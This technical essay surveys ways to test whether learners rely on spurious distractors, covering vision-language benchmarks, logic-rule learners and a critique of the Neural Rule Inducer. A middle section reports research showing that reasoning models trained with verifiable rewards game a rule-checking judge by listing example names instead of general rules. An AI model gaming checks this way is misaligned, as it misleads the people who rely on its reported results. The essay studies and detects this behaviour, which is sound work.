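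*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, scored 75.3% on average and 47.2% in the worst group on Waterbirds without training on it. Some newer models depend little on backgrounds in other tests. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), turning the background grey lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on flowers and 1.2 on dogs, while altering the colours of the flower or dog itself lowered it by 12.6 and 6.6 points. This is a milder test than Waterbirds, because a grey background doesn't point to a wrong answer.

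*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports much worse results. The best of 15 vision-language models answered only 37.1% of its multiple-choice questions correctly. The benchmark was built from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong because of a misleading cue, so this selection partly explains the low scores. The results show that such failures occur in current types of model, but not how common they are.

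### Edits that change more than the distractor

Flipping a distractor bit in a table changes nothing else, but editing a distractor in a text or picture may also change the correct label. A learner that uses the true rule will then correctly change its answer, and the tester will mistake this for reliance on the distractor.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a correction for faulty edits. If a share δ of the edits is faulty, the rate of change on sound edits is at most the observed rate divided by 1 − δ. To find the lowest possible rate, the tester assumes that every faulty edit changed the answer and subtracts δ from the observed rate before dividing by 1 − δ.

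Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the edits in their search for shortcuts, and 94 preserved the label. With δ = 0.06, an observed rate of 12% would mean a true rate between 6.4% and 12.8%. But because they checked only 100 edits, the real share of faulty edits could be as high as about 12.6%, and faulty edits alone might then account for every change.

An edit can also make the input strange. To test whether negation words mislead models, Yuan and colleagues appended phrases like "and green is not red" to hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. It also fell to 67.4% when they appended phrases like "and red is red", which contain no negation. Some of the first drop therefore probably comes from the odd wording, although the two tests aren't strictly comparable because the second added its phrases five times.

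A control edit can measure this effect. Alavi compares each edit with "null" edits known to be irrelevant. The best control is an edit of the same kind and size that doesn't involve the cue. If a language model's answers vary between runs, the tester should also ask the unedited question twice to measure how often answers change without an edit.

Deleting words can make a model favour one answer. After the nouns were deleted from MNLI examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single answer to 87% of them, compared with 52% before. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but the figure was 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its preference for one answer.

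### Missing skill

A learner may fail on conflict examples because it can't do the task, whatever the distractor's value. In the table of six learners, the rule "A0 AND A1" doesn't use C, but its worst-group accuracy is 57.1%. A tester can detect this by comparing groups with the same label, since the rule finds 57.1% of positive examples whether C is 1 or 0. The same comparison would help explain CLIP's 47.2% on Waterbirds, which could partly reflect a tendency to label too many birds as landbirds, or too many as waterbirds.

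Low HANS scores may also have causes other than the word-overlap shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on MNLI without the entailment examples that had high word overlap or the contradiction examples that had negation in the hypothesis. It still scored only 54.3% on HANS, about the same as BERT trained on the full set. The model can't have learned the word-overlap shortcut from the removed examples, so at least some of its errors probably have another cause. A different training method reached 71.9% with the same reduced data, which suggests that the data contained some of what the model needed.

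McCoy and colleagues argued that BERT's problem was mostly not a lack of ability. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on examples that swapped them. After the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of the test.

BERT might have just memorised the templates, so the training was repeated with some templates held back. BERT then scored 100% on the withheld swaps of subject and object, but 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, after training on passive sentences that don't. It had probably replaced one shortcut with another, treating every passive premise as non-entailment.

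Sometimes examining a model's internals reveals an ability that its answers don't show. The language models in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) often gave answers such as "bird" for an animal that cannot fly. Yet the word "cannot" weakened their preference for "bird". Disabling some attention modules, the parts that carry information between words, largely restored the expected behaviour.

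If the tester can retrain the learner, a simpler check is to train it again on the same number of examples with the distractor randomized. If the learner scores 10% on the reversed set after training at q = 0.9 but 100% after training at q = 0.5, it can learn the true rule and the distractor caused the failure. If it does badly both times, its scores on the reversed set are weak evidence of whether it relies on a shortcut.

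### Distractors that work together

Testing distractors one at a time can miss a shortcut that uses several. Suppose a model picks the right label when its score is positive. The causal feature adds 3 to the score, and each of two distractors adds 2 if it matches the right label and subtracts 2 if it doesn't. When both match, the score is 7. Flipping either one lowers the score to 3, which leaves the answer the same, but flipping both lowers it to −1 and changes the answer. UrbanCars showed a similar effect.

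Alavi shows that when every distractor matches the label throughout the data, a model can rely on distractors even though no single edit changes its answer. A search for shortcuts that stops at that point may therefore stop too early. Measuring how far each edit moves the model's score avoids this problem. In the example, flipping one distractor leaves the answer unchanged but moves the score by 4, which reveals the reliance.

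Many online services return only the answer, without scores. The tester can then flip all the distractors at once, but this misses a learner that uses C1 XOR C2, because flipping both leaves their XOR the same. Setting each distractor by a separate coin flip catches this learner. It would change a quarter of the answers in the example with scores and half of the XOR learner's answers. Because 32 distractors have over four billion combinations, random draws are also the only practical way to cover them.

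### Right answers that hide a followed cue

A distractor can affect the steps a learner takes without changing its answer, as the search cues did in the tool-use study. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) examined how often language models select a distractor while reasoning. GPT-4's final accuracy on school maths problems was 85.5% without an added cue and 84.2% with a word-overlap cue, so final answers alone would have revealed little about its reasoning steps. A tester interested in these steps has to record them, such as which tool the model called or which fact it used, for both members of each pair.

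The same thing can happen in a decision tree. If C is at the root and both branches contain the complete true rule, the tree tests C on every example, but flipping C never changes the label it returns. This tree would get a perfect result on all four procedures that test the learner itself, and only reading the tree would reveal that it tests C.

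## Testing the written rule

If the learner outputs an explicit rule, a tester can read it and run it on any input. The tester can also check whether the rule mentions a distractor, whether it is equivalent to the true rule, and whether it still works when the objects in the data are renamed. These checks apply only to a rule that the learner uses, since a rule extracted afterwards from an opaque model may describe that model badly.

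### Reading the rule and comparing truth tables

The tester first searches the written rule for each distractor on their list. This requires no data or knowledge of the true rule, but it misses any distractor that isn't listed.

The second check requires the true rule, because it tests whether the learned rule is logically equivalent to it. Two rules are logically equivalent if they give the same label to every possible input. Five binary features allow 32 inputs, so a short program can run both rules on all of them and count the disagreements. It can also count how often flipping feature C changes the learned rule's label.

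| Learned rule | Mentions C | Wrong inputs, out of 32 | Answer changes with C, out of 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A0 AND A1 AND C) OR (A0 AND A1 AND NOT C) OR (B0 AND B1) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (A0 AND A1) OR (A1 AND B0) | No | 6 | 0 |
| (A0 AND A1 AND C) OR (B0 AND B1) | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| (A0 AND A1) OR C | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| C | Yes | 16 | 16 |

The top rule contains a distractor, C, but is equivalent to the true rule. It splits A0 AND A1 into a case where C is 1 and a case where C is 0, and gives label 1 in both. A change in the correlation between C and the label therefore can't reduce its accuracy. The rule is still longer than necessary, and a reader might wrongly conclude that C matters.

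*DatalogBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write logic programs, checks for a similar problem. A program can produce every expected output while containing a rule that never influences any of them. An automatic check for such rules found none in the 136 reference programs. The check would not flag the top rule in the table, because both clauses with C contribute to the output. The tester has to flip C to see that its value has no effect.

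The second rule includes no distractor and correctly labels all eight training examples in the running example, but is wrong on 6 of the 32 inputs. For instance, it predicts 0 when only B0 and B1 are 1. The third rule would be easy to miss in an ordinary test, because its same-distribution accuracy at q = 0.9 is about 98%.

With 32 distractors, there are 36 features and about 69 billion possible inputs. The tester can ignore any feature that appears in neither rule, so testing a learned rule with three distractors takes at most 128 inputs. For larger rules, a logic solver can search for an input on which the two rules give different outputs. If it proves that no such input exists, the rules are equivalent.

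The tester should leave out any impossible inputs. For example, if one feature means that a car is red and another that the same car is blue, they can't both be 1. The tester should still include possible inputs that are missing from the training data, because at q = 1 leaving them out would make "1 when C" look equivalent to the true rule.

### Renaming the objects

Examples often have names, and a learner that sees the names can use them in its rule. Suppose the eight training rows are named r1 to r8, and only the first four have label 1. The rule "1 when the name is r1, r2, r3 or r4" labels all eight rows correctly and doesn't mention C. It is useless for new cases, as a rule based on social security numbers would be.

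To detect this, the tester gives every row a new name, leaves the features and labels alone, and runs the same rule again.

| Learned rule | Right with old names, out of 8 | Right with new names, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1) | 8 | 8 |
| Name is r1, r2, r3 or r4 | 8 | 4 |
| (A0 AND A1) OR name is r3 | 8 | 7 |
| (A0 AND A1) OR (A1 AND B0) | 8 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

The third rule is mostly general but includes one memorised exception, so its score changes when the names do. The last two rules are wrong but score the same both times because they don't use names. A rule can also mention a name and still pass, as "the true rule OR name is r1" does, because r1 has label 1 anyway. The test detects reliance on names only when it affects the labels of these examples. Its advantage is that it requires neither the true rule nor a list of distractors.

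The new names should be ones the learner has never seen. If the tester shuffled the old names instead, the list of four would still be right in one shuffle out of 70.

### Trains with new names

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* and called it isomorphic perturbation testing. "Isomorphic" means that the original task and the renamed copy have the same logical structure.

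The tasks came from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each task describes several trains and the attributes of their cars, such as colour and length. The model is given the direction of each train, east or west, and writes a rule in the logic language Prolog for which trains go east. For example, the true rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car.

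A program generates each task by choosing a true rule, creating trains, and labelling them with the rule until it has enough for each direction. The 1,000 test tasks cover 20 levels, over which the number of trains rises from 2 to 32 and the true rule grows from one condition to five. The benchmark's judge runs the model's rule on the trains in the task and accepts it if it gives every train the right direction. This allows for different ways of writing the same rule, but it measures accuracy only on the training examples. The same kind of judge would accept (A0 AND A1) OR (A1 AND B0) in the running example.

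In the new test, a program checks each output twice, first on the original trains and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name. Attributes such as "red" and "short" stay the same. An output counts as a shortcut if it is right about every original train but not about every renamed one. Outputs that only list the eastbound trains by name pass the first check and fail the second. Some outputs put the names inside what looks like an ordinary rule, so running the rule is a more reliable check than skimming it.

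The model answers only once, so random variation in its answers can't explain a difference between the two checks. *LGMT* (2026) also renames an object or predicate, but then has the model judge again whether a conclusion follows from its premises. This tests whether the model is consistent rather than whether a particular rule is general.

The table shows the number of shortcuts. Each model attempted 500 tasks in each half of the benchmark.

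| Model | Levels 1 to 10 | Levels 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3, two sizes | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 chat | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues report 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20, though their counts for individual models add up to one more in each range. GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts. Without it, the totals are 4 and 128, so the increase with difficulty does not depend on that model.

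Shortcuts can greatly inflate a score. In the hardest quarter of the benchmark, GPT-5 nano gave a rule that passed both checks in 3% of tasks and a shortcut in another 74%. Judging with only the original names would have put its accuracy at about 77%.

GPT-5 mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the counts by model). The share of the hardest tasks where its rule passed both checks also rose with effort, from 8% to 23% to 44%.

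Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the model's output determines the reward. The Ministral models, which reason without this training, produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B produced none either, but OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13. However, OpenAI's training methods are not public, so the comparison between its models relies on assumptions about those methods.

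A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. The copies differed only in their reward, which came from the check with the original names for one copy and the check with new names for the other. They measured both rewards throughout training, on a scale up to 10.

In the first run, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The reward with the original names then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero. The weaker check therefore caused this model to rely on names. However, there was only one run with each reward, and larger models may behave differently.

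The study covers one benchmark, and newer models have superseded the ones it tested. *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a later source from the same research group, AIML-TUDA, covers 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Thirty produced no shortcuts, including newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. About 97% of the shortcuts came from OpenAI's models, including its open-weight ones, so the problem looks less general than the first study suggested.

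The leaderboard results also weaken the link with reasoning effort. As effort rose from low to medium to high, the count went from 70 to 368 to 325 for GPT-5 nano, and from 4 to 57 to 11 for GPT-OSS 120B. AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)* is a public tool that runs both checks on a single rule, so testers can repeat the procedure on newer models.

### Why a colour passes the test

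Suppose the true rule is "has a long car", but every eastbound train in the task also has a red car and no westbound train does. The rule "has a red car" then classifies all the original trains correctly. Renaming the trains and cars doesn't change their colours, so the rule also classifies the renamed copy correctly and passes the test as genuine. Colour is a distractor here, like C at q = 1.

In levels 1 to 5 of SLR-Bench, the generator pairs each eastbound train with a westbound one that differs only in the features the true rule uses. If the true rule is about length, both trains in a pair have the same colours, so no rule based on colour can separate them.

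From level 6, the generator draws the attributes at random, so a distractor can match by chance. Level 6 has six trains per task. A condition that holds for each train with probability one half matches all six directions in one task out of 64. With 30 such independent conditions, at least one matches in about 38% of tasks. Later levels have more trains, so any one condition matches less often, but their larger vocabulary also allows many more combinations of conditions.

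Renaming the colours as well would not solve the problem. If the tester replaces "red" with a new word in both the data and the rule, every rule still fits. If the tester replaces words only in the data, "has a red car" fails, but so does "has a long car" once "long" is renamed. Renaming preserves every correlation, so it can't separate a cause from a distractor that always accompanies it. The tester has to break the correlation, for instance by recolouring the cars at random while keeping each train's direction, or compare the learned rule directly with the true one.

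### Rules written in words

Renaming values is a useful test when their names are arbitrary by design. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. The text version represents colours by the numbers 0 to 9. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples but, unlike the intended rule, could remove different shapes if the colours were renumbered.

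No program can run rules like these directly, so Beger and colleagues graded them by hand. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles as text, and people who saw them as images solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The figure for people is less certain because graders could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

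A model can also state the right rule and then apply it wrongly. When o3 was given the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but gave the right answer in only 29.2%. If the rule is written in Prolog, a program applies it, so a wrong answer can't come from the model misapplying its own rule.

The same ambiguity affects a larger version of the benchmark. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models ten test grids per puzzle, so that a rule based on incidental colours or arrangements would be less likely to succeed every time. The best average accuracy was 63.5%, but even the best model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of puzzles. Some of those failures may come from wrong rules and others from mistakes in applying the right one.

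### Newer benchmarks with written rules

Scores on SLR-Bench have risen since the first results. In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had coding models write search programs for the tasks and used GPT-OSS 120B only where those programs failed. This combination solved 86.7% of all tasks and 58.4% of the hardest quarter, compared with 79.6% and 34.4% for GPT-OSS alone with repeated feedback.

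The accepted rules had on average 0.9 fewer conditions than the true rules. Naik and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the many shorter ways to write an equivalent rule. But the judge also accepts a shorter rule that merely fits the trains in the task, and the average length can't distinguish such rules from equivalent ones. Running the accepted rules on new trains would help tell them apart.

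*ALBI* (2026) reports even better results on 30 standard tasks from inductive logic programming. Its system repeatedly proposes and tests rules, and for each task it found a rule that fitted the examples. It did so with each of three newer models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These results have the same limitation, because a rule counted as a success if it fitted the given examples.

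*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) is a stricter benchmark. Each problem contains several small "worlds" of objects with properties and relations, and the model must write one logical formula that picks out the labelled objects in all of them. For tasks where the model is given every fact, the generator keeps a pool of about 1,500 wrong formulas and accepts a new world only if it rules out at least one that fits all the earlier worlds. It also rejects a problem if a single property or relation, or part of the true formula, fits all the labels. These filters would remove many problems in which an attribute like colour could be mistaken for the true rule.

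Batzoglou also tested the models' formulas on new worlds labelled by the true formula. Formulas close to the true one in size generalised far better than much longer ones, which often fitted the original worlds by handling them case by case. On problems with some facts missing, GPT-5.4 found a valid formula 93.5% of the time, but only 64.0% of the time if the formula could have at most 25 more elements than the true one. Excess length is therefore a useful sign that a rule may not generalise even though it fits all the examples. It does not help detect reliance on C, however, because "1 when C" is much shorter than the true rule.

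## A worked assessment: the Neural Rule Inducer with 32 distractors

Phua's Neural Rule Inducer (NRI) returns an explicit DNF rule, so a tester can apply all the checks described so far. Phua gave it data with up to 32 distractors, each matching the label at a rate between 0.1 and 0.9. NRI's accuracy stayed above 92% in every setting and was 97.6% with 32 distractors at a match rate of 0.9. Phua attributes this to the model ignoring the distractors. Whether the scores support that explanation depends on how Phua measured accuracy and what the model learned in training.

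### How the model chooses literals

Most rule learners start from scratch on each dataset. NRI is a neural network that users can apply to new data without retraining. Phua trained it once, on about four million artificial tasks. Each task has 24 to 48 examples and 6 to 12 coin-flip features, and its labels come from a random DNF rule with up to six clauses and up to four literals per clause.

For each literal, the network receives 18 statistics but not the feature's name. The statistics include how often the literal is true among positive examples, how often among negative ones, and how strongly it varies with the other literals on average. The network then fills eight clause slots at once. In each slot it gives every literal a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and the literals with high gates form the clause. On a diabetes dataset, for example, it returned "glucose above the median AND age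 above the median".

Phua hypothesizes that "a high class-conditional rate indicates a variable belongs in a rule". This works well for telling causal features from noise but badly for telling them from predictive distractors, as the rates in the running example show.

| Feature | Share with value 1, positive examples | Share with value 1, negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | 71% | 33% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% |
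| Distractor at q = 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| Distractor at q = 0.9 | 90% | 10% |

A model that selected literals by these two rates alone would choose the distractor at 0.9 before A0. The other statistics could help in principle. With 32 distractors at 0.9, each distractor varies with the other literals about twice as strongly as A0 does, because all the distractors follow the label. But the model would have to learn in training to count this pattern against a literal.

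### Training distractors that carry no information

Phua included three distractors in each training task, with agreement rates of 0.3 and 0.7 in the two halves of the data. He then shuffled the examples so the model couldn't tell which half each came from. He wanted the model to learn to reject features that work in one half and fail in the other.

After the shuffle, however, every combination of the three distractors is as common among positive examples as among negative ones. The only trace of the two environments is that any two of these distractors agree in 58% of examples instead of 50%. A model can therefore do well in training by discarding these three as noise, without learning anything about unstable correlations.

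*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) showed that a learner cannot identify invariant features without environment labels unless it has other information or a suitable inductive bias. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) illustrates this with a small example. One number sets how closely the causal part of the data follows the label, and it is 0.2 in both environments. The corresponding number for the spurious part is 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. Once the environments are mixed, both numbers are 0.2, so the two parts predict the label equally well. In NRI's training data, mixing goes further and makes the distractors useless for prediction.

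Phua expects the network to notice the inconsistency by attending to individual examples. His published equations don't seem to allow this. The attention step starts from a literal's 18 statistics and combines them with example summaries that are the same for every literal. Two literals with identical statistics therefore always get identical gates, even if one is reliable throughout the data and the other only in half of it.

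NRI's training scores each rule on the same examples that produced it. A different design would discourage shortcuts more strongly. *Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) generates tables in which some columns closely follow the label in the rows the model learns from, but follow it more weakly or in the opposite direction in the rows it has to predict. Relying on those columns therefore reduces accuracy. It is not yet clear how well this design works, because Bouadi and colleagues tested their models on ordinary benchmarks, which mostly preserve such correlations.

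Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tested a design of this kind in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained a transformer to classify bird pictures from labelled examples in its input. The background matched the bird in most of those examples but was balanced in the pictures to be classified. When they made the background especially easy to detect, this training gave much higher worst-group accuracy than the usual method. But the model's robustness did not transfer to other tasks with distractors. A second model, trained on many artificial tasks, handled new tasks perfectly if their data came from a similar process, but was more brittle than conventional methods under severe shifts. Unlike NRI's training distractors, its test distractors predict the label overall, which is exactly the difference that matters here.

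### A loss that flips literals

Phua's second device is part of the training loss. He reasons that if a literal belongs in the rule, flipping it should make its clause false. For each positive example, the program flips the literals that the model selected, recalculates the clauses, and adds to the loss if they are still true.

However, flipping any true literal in a conjunction makes the conjunction false. For example, when A0, A1 and C are all 1, setting either A0 or C to 0 makes the clause A0 AND A1 AND C false. NRI's clauses have values between 0 and 1 during training, but flipping a true literal with a gate of 0.9 still multiplies the clause's value by 0.1, whether or not the literal is causal.

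To separate A0 from C, Phua would need to test whether flipping the feature changes the *label*, but his loss measures only whether the flip changes the model's own clause. He generates the training labels from a known rule, so he could compute the correct label after each flip and check whether it changed.

This loss term can even favour a distractor. Suppose the model has two clauses, all gates are 0 or 1, and the program flips all of a clause's selected literals together. In the running example, the average loss from this term is 0.077 for the true rule, but only 0.046 if C, at q = 0.9, joins the first clause. This is because flipping A0 and A1 when both are 0 makes the clause A0 AND A1 true, which the term penalises, and adding C usually prevents this. Other parts of the training loss reward accurate predictions, so the model won't necessarily learn the rule with C.

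A companion term flips the literals that the model did *not* select and penalises any change in the prediction. This makes the model's predictions consistent with its stated rule, but it does not affect whether C is in the rule.

Phua also trained the model without the necessity loss. Average accuracy on real datasets fell from 74.8% to 74.1%, a small drop relative to standard deviations of about four points. He reports that the model selected more spurious literals without this loss but gives no count. There is no comparable run without the three training distractors, so their contribution is unknown.

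### What the 97.6% could mean

In the distractor test, Phua added 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32 distractors to each task. Each distractor matched the label with probability ρ, whether the label was 0 or 1, so ρ is the agreement rate q. He varied ρ from 0.1 to 0.9. With 32 distractors, accuracy was 97.6% at ρ = 0.9 and 96.7% at ρ = 0.1.

He does not say whether he broke the correlation before measuring accuracy, or whether he used new examples. The description gives one rate per task and mentions no separate test set, so the most natural reading is that the correlation persisted. The public materials don't settle the question. The model's download page on Hugging Face, *Neural Rule Inducer (NRI)*, describes the full evaluation code as private, and the only public evaluation script it names is for real datasets.

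That page and the paper also give different figures for how much of a dataset the model used to induce each rule in the main experiment on real data. The figure is about 20% in the paper and about 4% on the page. A reader therefore can't safely infer the missing details of the distractor test from Phua's other experiments.

If the correlation persisted, the distractors alone could explain many of the scores. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote of the distractors, assuming that their mismatches with the label are independent given the label. If both labels are also equally common, no rule that uses only the distractors can do better.

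| Distractors | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| 8 | 71% | 87% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 16 | 79% | 95% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 32 | 87% | 99% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |

The figures for rates of 0.4 down to 0.1 match those for 0.6 up to 0.9. If the nine rates were evenly spaced, there were 36 settings with distractors, and in 18 of them the vote is right more than 92% of the time. High accuracy in those settings can't show whether a model ignores the distractors or uses only them.

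NRI can express accurate rules that use only distractors, even though its eight clauses can't express a vote of all 32. If C1 to C4 are distractors that each match the label 90% of the time, the rule (C1 AND C2) OR (C3 AND C4) has the same shape as the true rule in the running example and is right 97.3% of the time. A rule that divides all 32 distractors among eight clauses of four is right 99.9% of the time.

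The distractors may also have helped NRI. In Phua's test of label noise, it scored 92.3% when all the labels were correct. If the two tests used similar rules, adding 32 strong distractors raised accuracy by about five points, which would not have happened if NRI ignored them. The set-ups may differ, so this is only a reason to suspect that NRI uses the distractors. Comparing scores within the distractor test is a firmer check, because a model that ignores distractors should do equally well at every agreement rate.

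The settings near 0.5 are better evidence for NRI. At 0.5 the distractors are coin flips, which can mislead a learner only through chance matches. At 0.6, the best possible use of the 32 distractors alone gives 87% accuracy. Scores above 92% in these settings mean that NRI found causal features among many weak or useless ones, if the labels were balanced and the test examples were new. Balance matters because a rule with a single clause of four literals gives label 1 in only 6.25% of examples, so always answering 0 would score 93.75%.

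TabPFN, a related model, also tolerates noise. It is a pretrained network that predicts labels for new rows of a table from the labelled rows it receives. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) describes it as robust to added random and correlated features, and suggests that it learned from its artificial training data which kinds of feature to attend to.

But TabPFN does use distractors that predict the label. *Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the distractor part of an input with values from another example and measured how far the prediction moved, then did the same for the causal part and divided the first change by the second. TabPFN's ratio closely followed the strength of the distractor's correlation relative to that of the causal part (r = 0.979). When the distractor was strong, giving a learner more examples sometimes raised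 the ratio, by a factor of up to 1.74. NRI works differently, since it either includes a literal or leaves it out, but the results for TabPFN, its closest relative, do not support the idea that this kind of training leads a model to ignore predictive distractors.

High accuracy doesn't show that NRI found the true rule either. In a separate test with 12 features, Phua checked whether its rules were logically equivalent to the true ones. They were equivalent in 99.5% of cases when the true rule was a single literal, but in only 24.0% when it had four clauses of three literals. Accuracy was between 85% and 100% throughout. For the distractor test, he reports neither this check nor results for other learners.

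One of NRI's published rules for real data contains likely distractors. On Spambase, a standard dataset of emails, it labelled a message as spam if the words "hp", "hpl", "george" and "meeting" were all no more frequent than usual. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard, including George Forman, assembled this dataset, and the legitimate messages came partly from their own work email. Adding "george" to an advertisement would not make it legitimate. These words predict the label in this data, so other learners might well choose them too, but the example shows that NRI does not reliably leave such features out.

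### An experiment that would settle the claim

The experiment needs more examples per task than NRI saw in training. With 36 examples and 32 distractors that each match a label with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one distractor matches every label is 52%. With 24 examples it is 93%. In those tasks the data cannot rule out a one-literal shortcut, so a failure would be weak evidence about the model. With 512 examples the chance is practically zero, and NRI still takes about 7.5 milliseconds per task. A second run with 48 examples would test whether going beyond the training range affects the result.

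The tester could reuse the 12 types of rule from Phua's recovery test, which have one to four clauses of one to three literals, and draw 200 random rules of each type. Each rule would have one version without distractors and others with 32 distractors at rates from 0.5 to 0.9. The column order should be random, because Phua put the distractors last, and when a table is wider than those in training, part of the network processes the extra columns with random, untrained weights.

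NRI would induce one rule per task. The tester would then apply that rule, unchanged, to new examples in which the distractors keep their correlation with the label, are set by coin flips, or match the label at the reversed rate. The table shows what several possible rules would score in the running example if each distractor matched the label at a rate of 0.9 in training.

| Learned rule | Same rate, 0.9 | Coin flips | Reversed, 0.1 |
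|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A0 AND A1 | 81.25% | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| (A0 AND A1) OR (C1 AND C2) | 95.9% | 71.9% | 35.9% |
| (C1 AND C2) OR (C3 AND C4) | 97.3% | 50.8% | 2.9% |
| Eight clauses of four distractors each | 99.9% | 51.2% | 0.05% |

Three of these rules score above 95% at the training rate and below 36% at the reversed one. If NRI ignores distractors, its accuracy should be the same in all three columns and close to its accuracy on the version without distractors. If accuracy already drops when the training distractors are coin flips, that would suggest the larger search is the cause rather than the correlation.

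The tester should also count the distractors in each rule and check whether the rule is equivalent to the true one. With 2,400 rules per setting, the margin of error on the overall recovery rate is at most two percentage points. For partly correct rules, the ratio that Vlontzos and colleagues used also helps. In the rule (A0 AND A1) OR C, for example, flipping C changes the answer for 12 of 16 pairs of inputs and flipping A0 changes it for 4 of 16, so the ratio is 3.

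A decision tree, RIPPER, L1-regularized logistic regression and TabPFN should receive the same tasks. With 512 clean examples, some of these methods may also do well when the correlation reverses. If they do, NRI's success would reflect an easy test more than its special training.

Retraining would show whether Phua's two devices matter. The tester could train one version of NRI without the three distractors, one without the necessity loss, and one with distractors that predict the label in the examples used to produce the rule but predict the opposite label in the examples used to score it. According to Hugging Face, the original training took about two and a half minutes on a single graphics card, so the tester could train each version many times with different random seeds.
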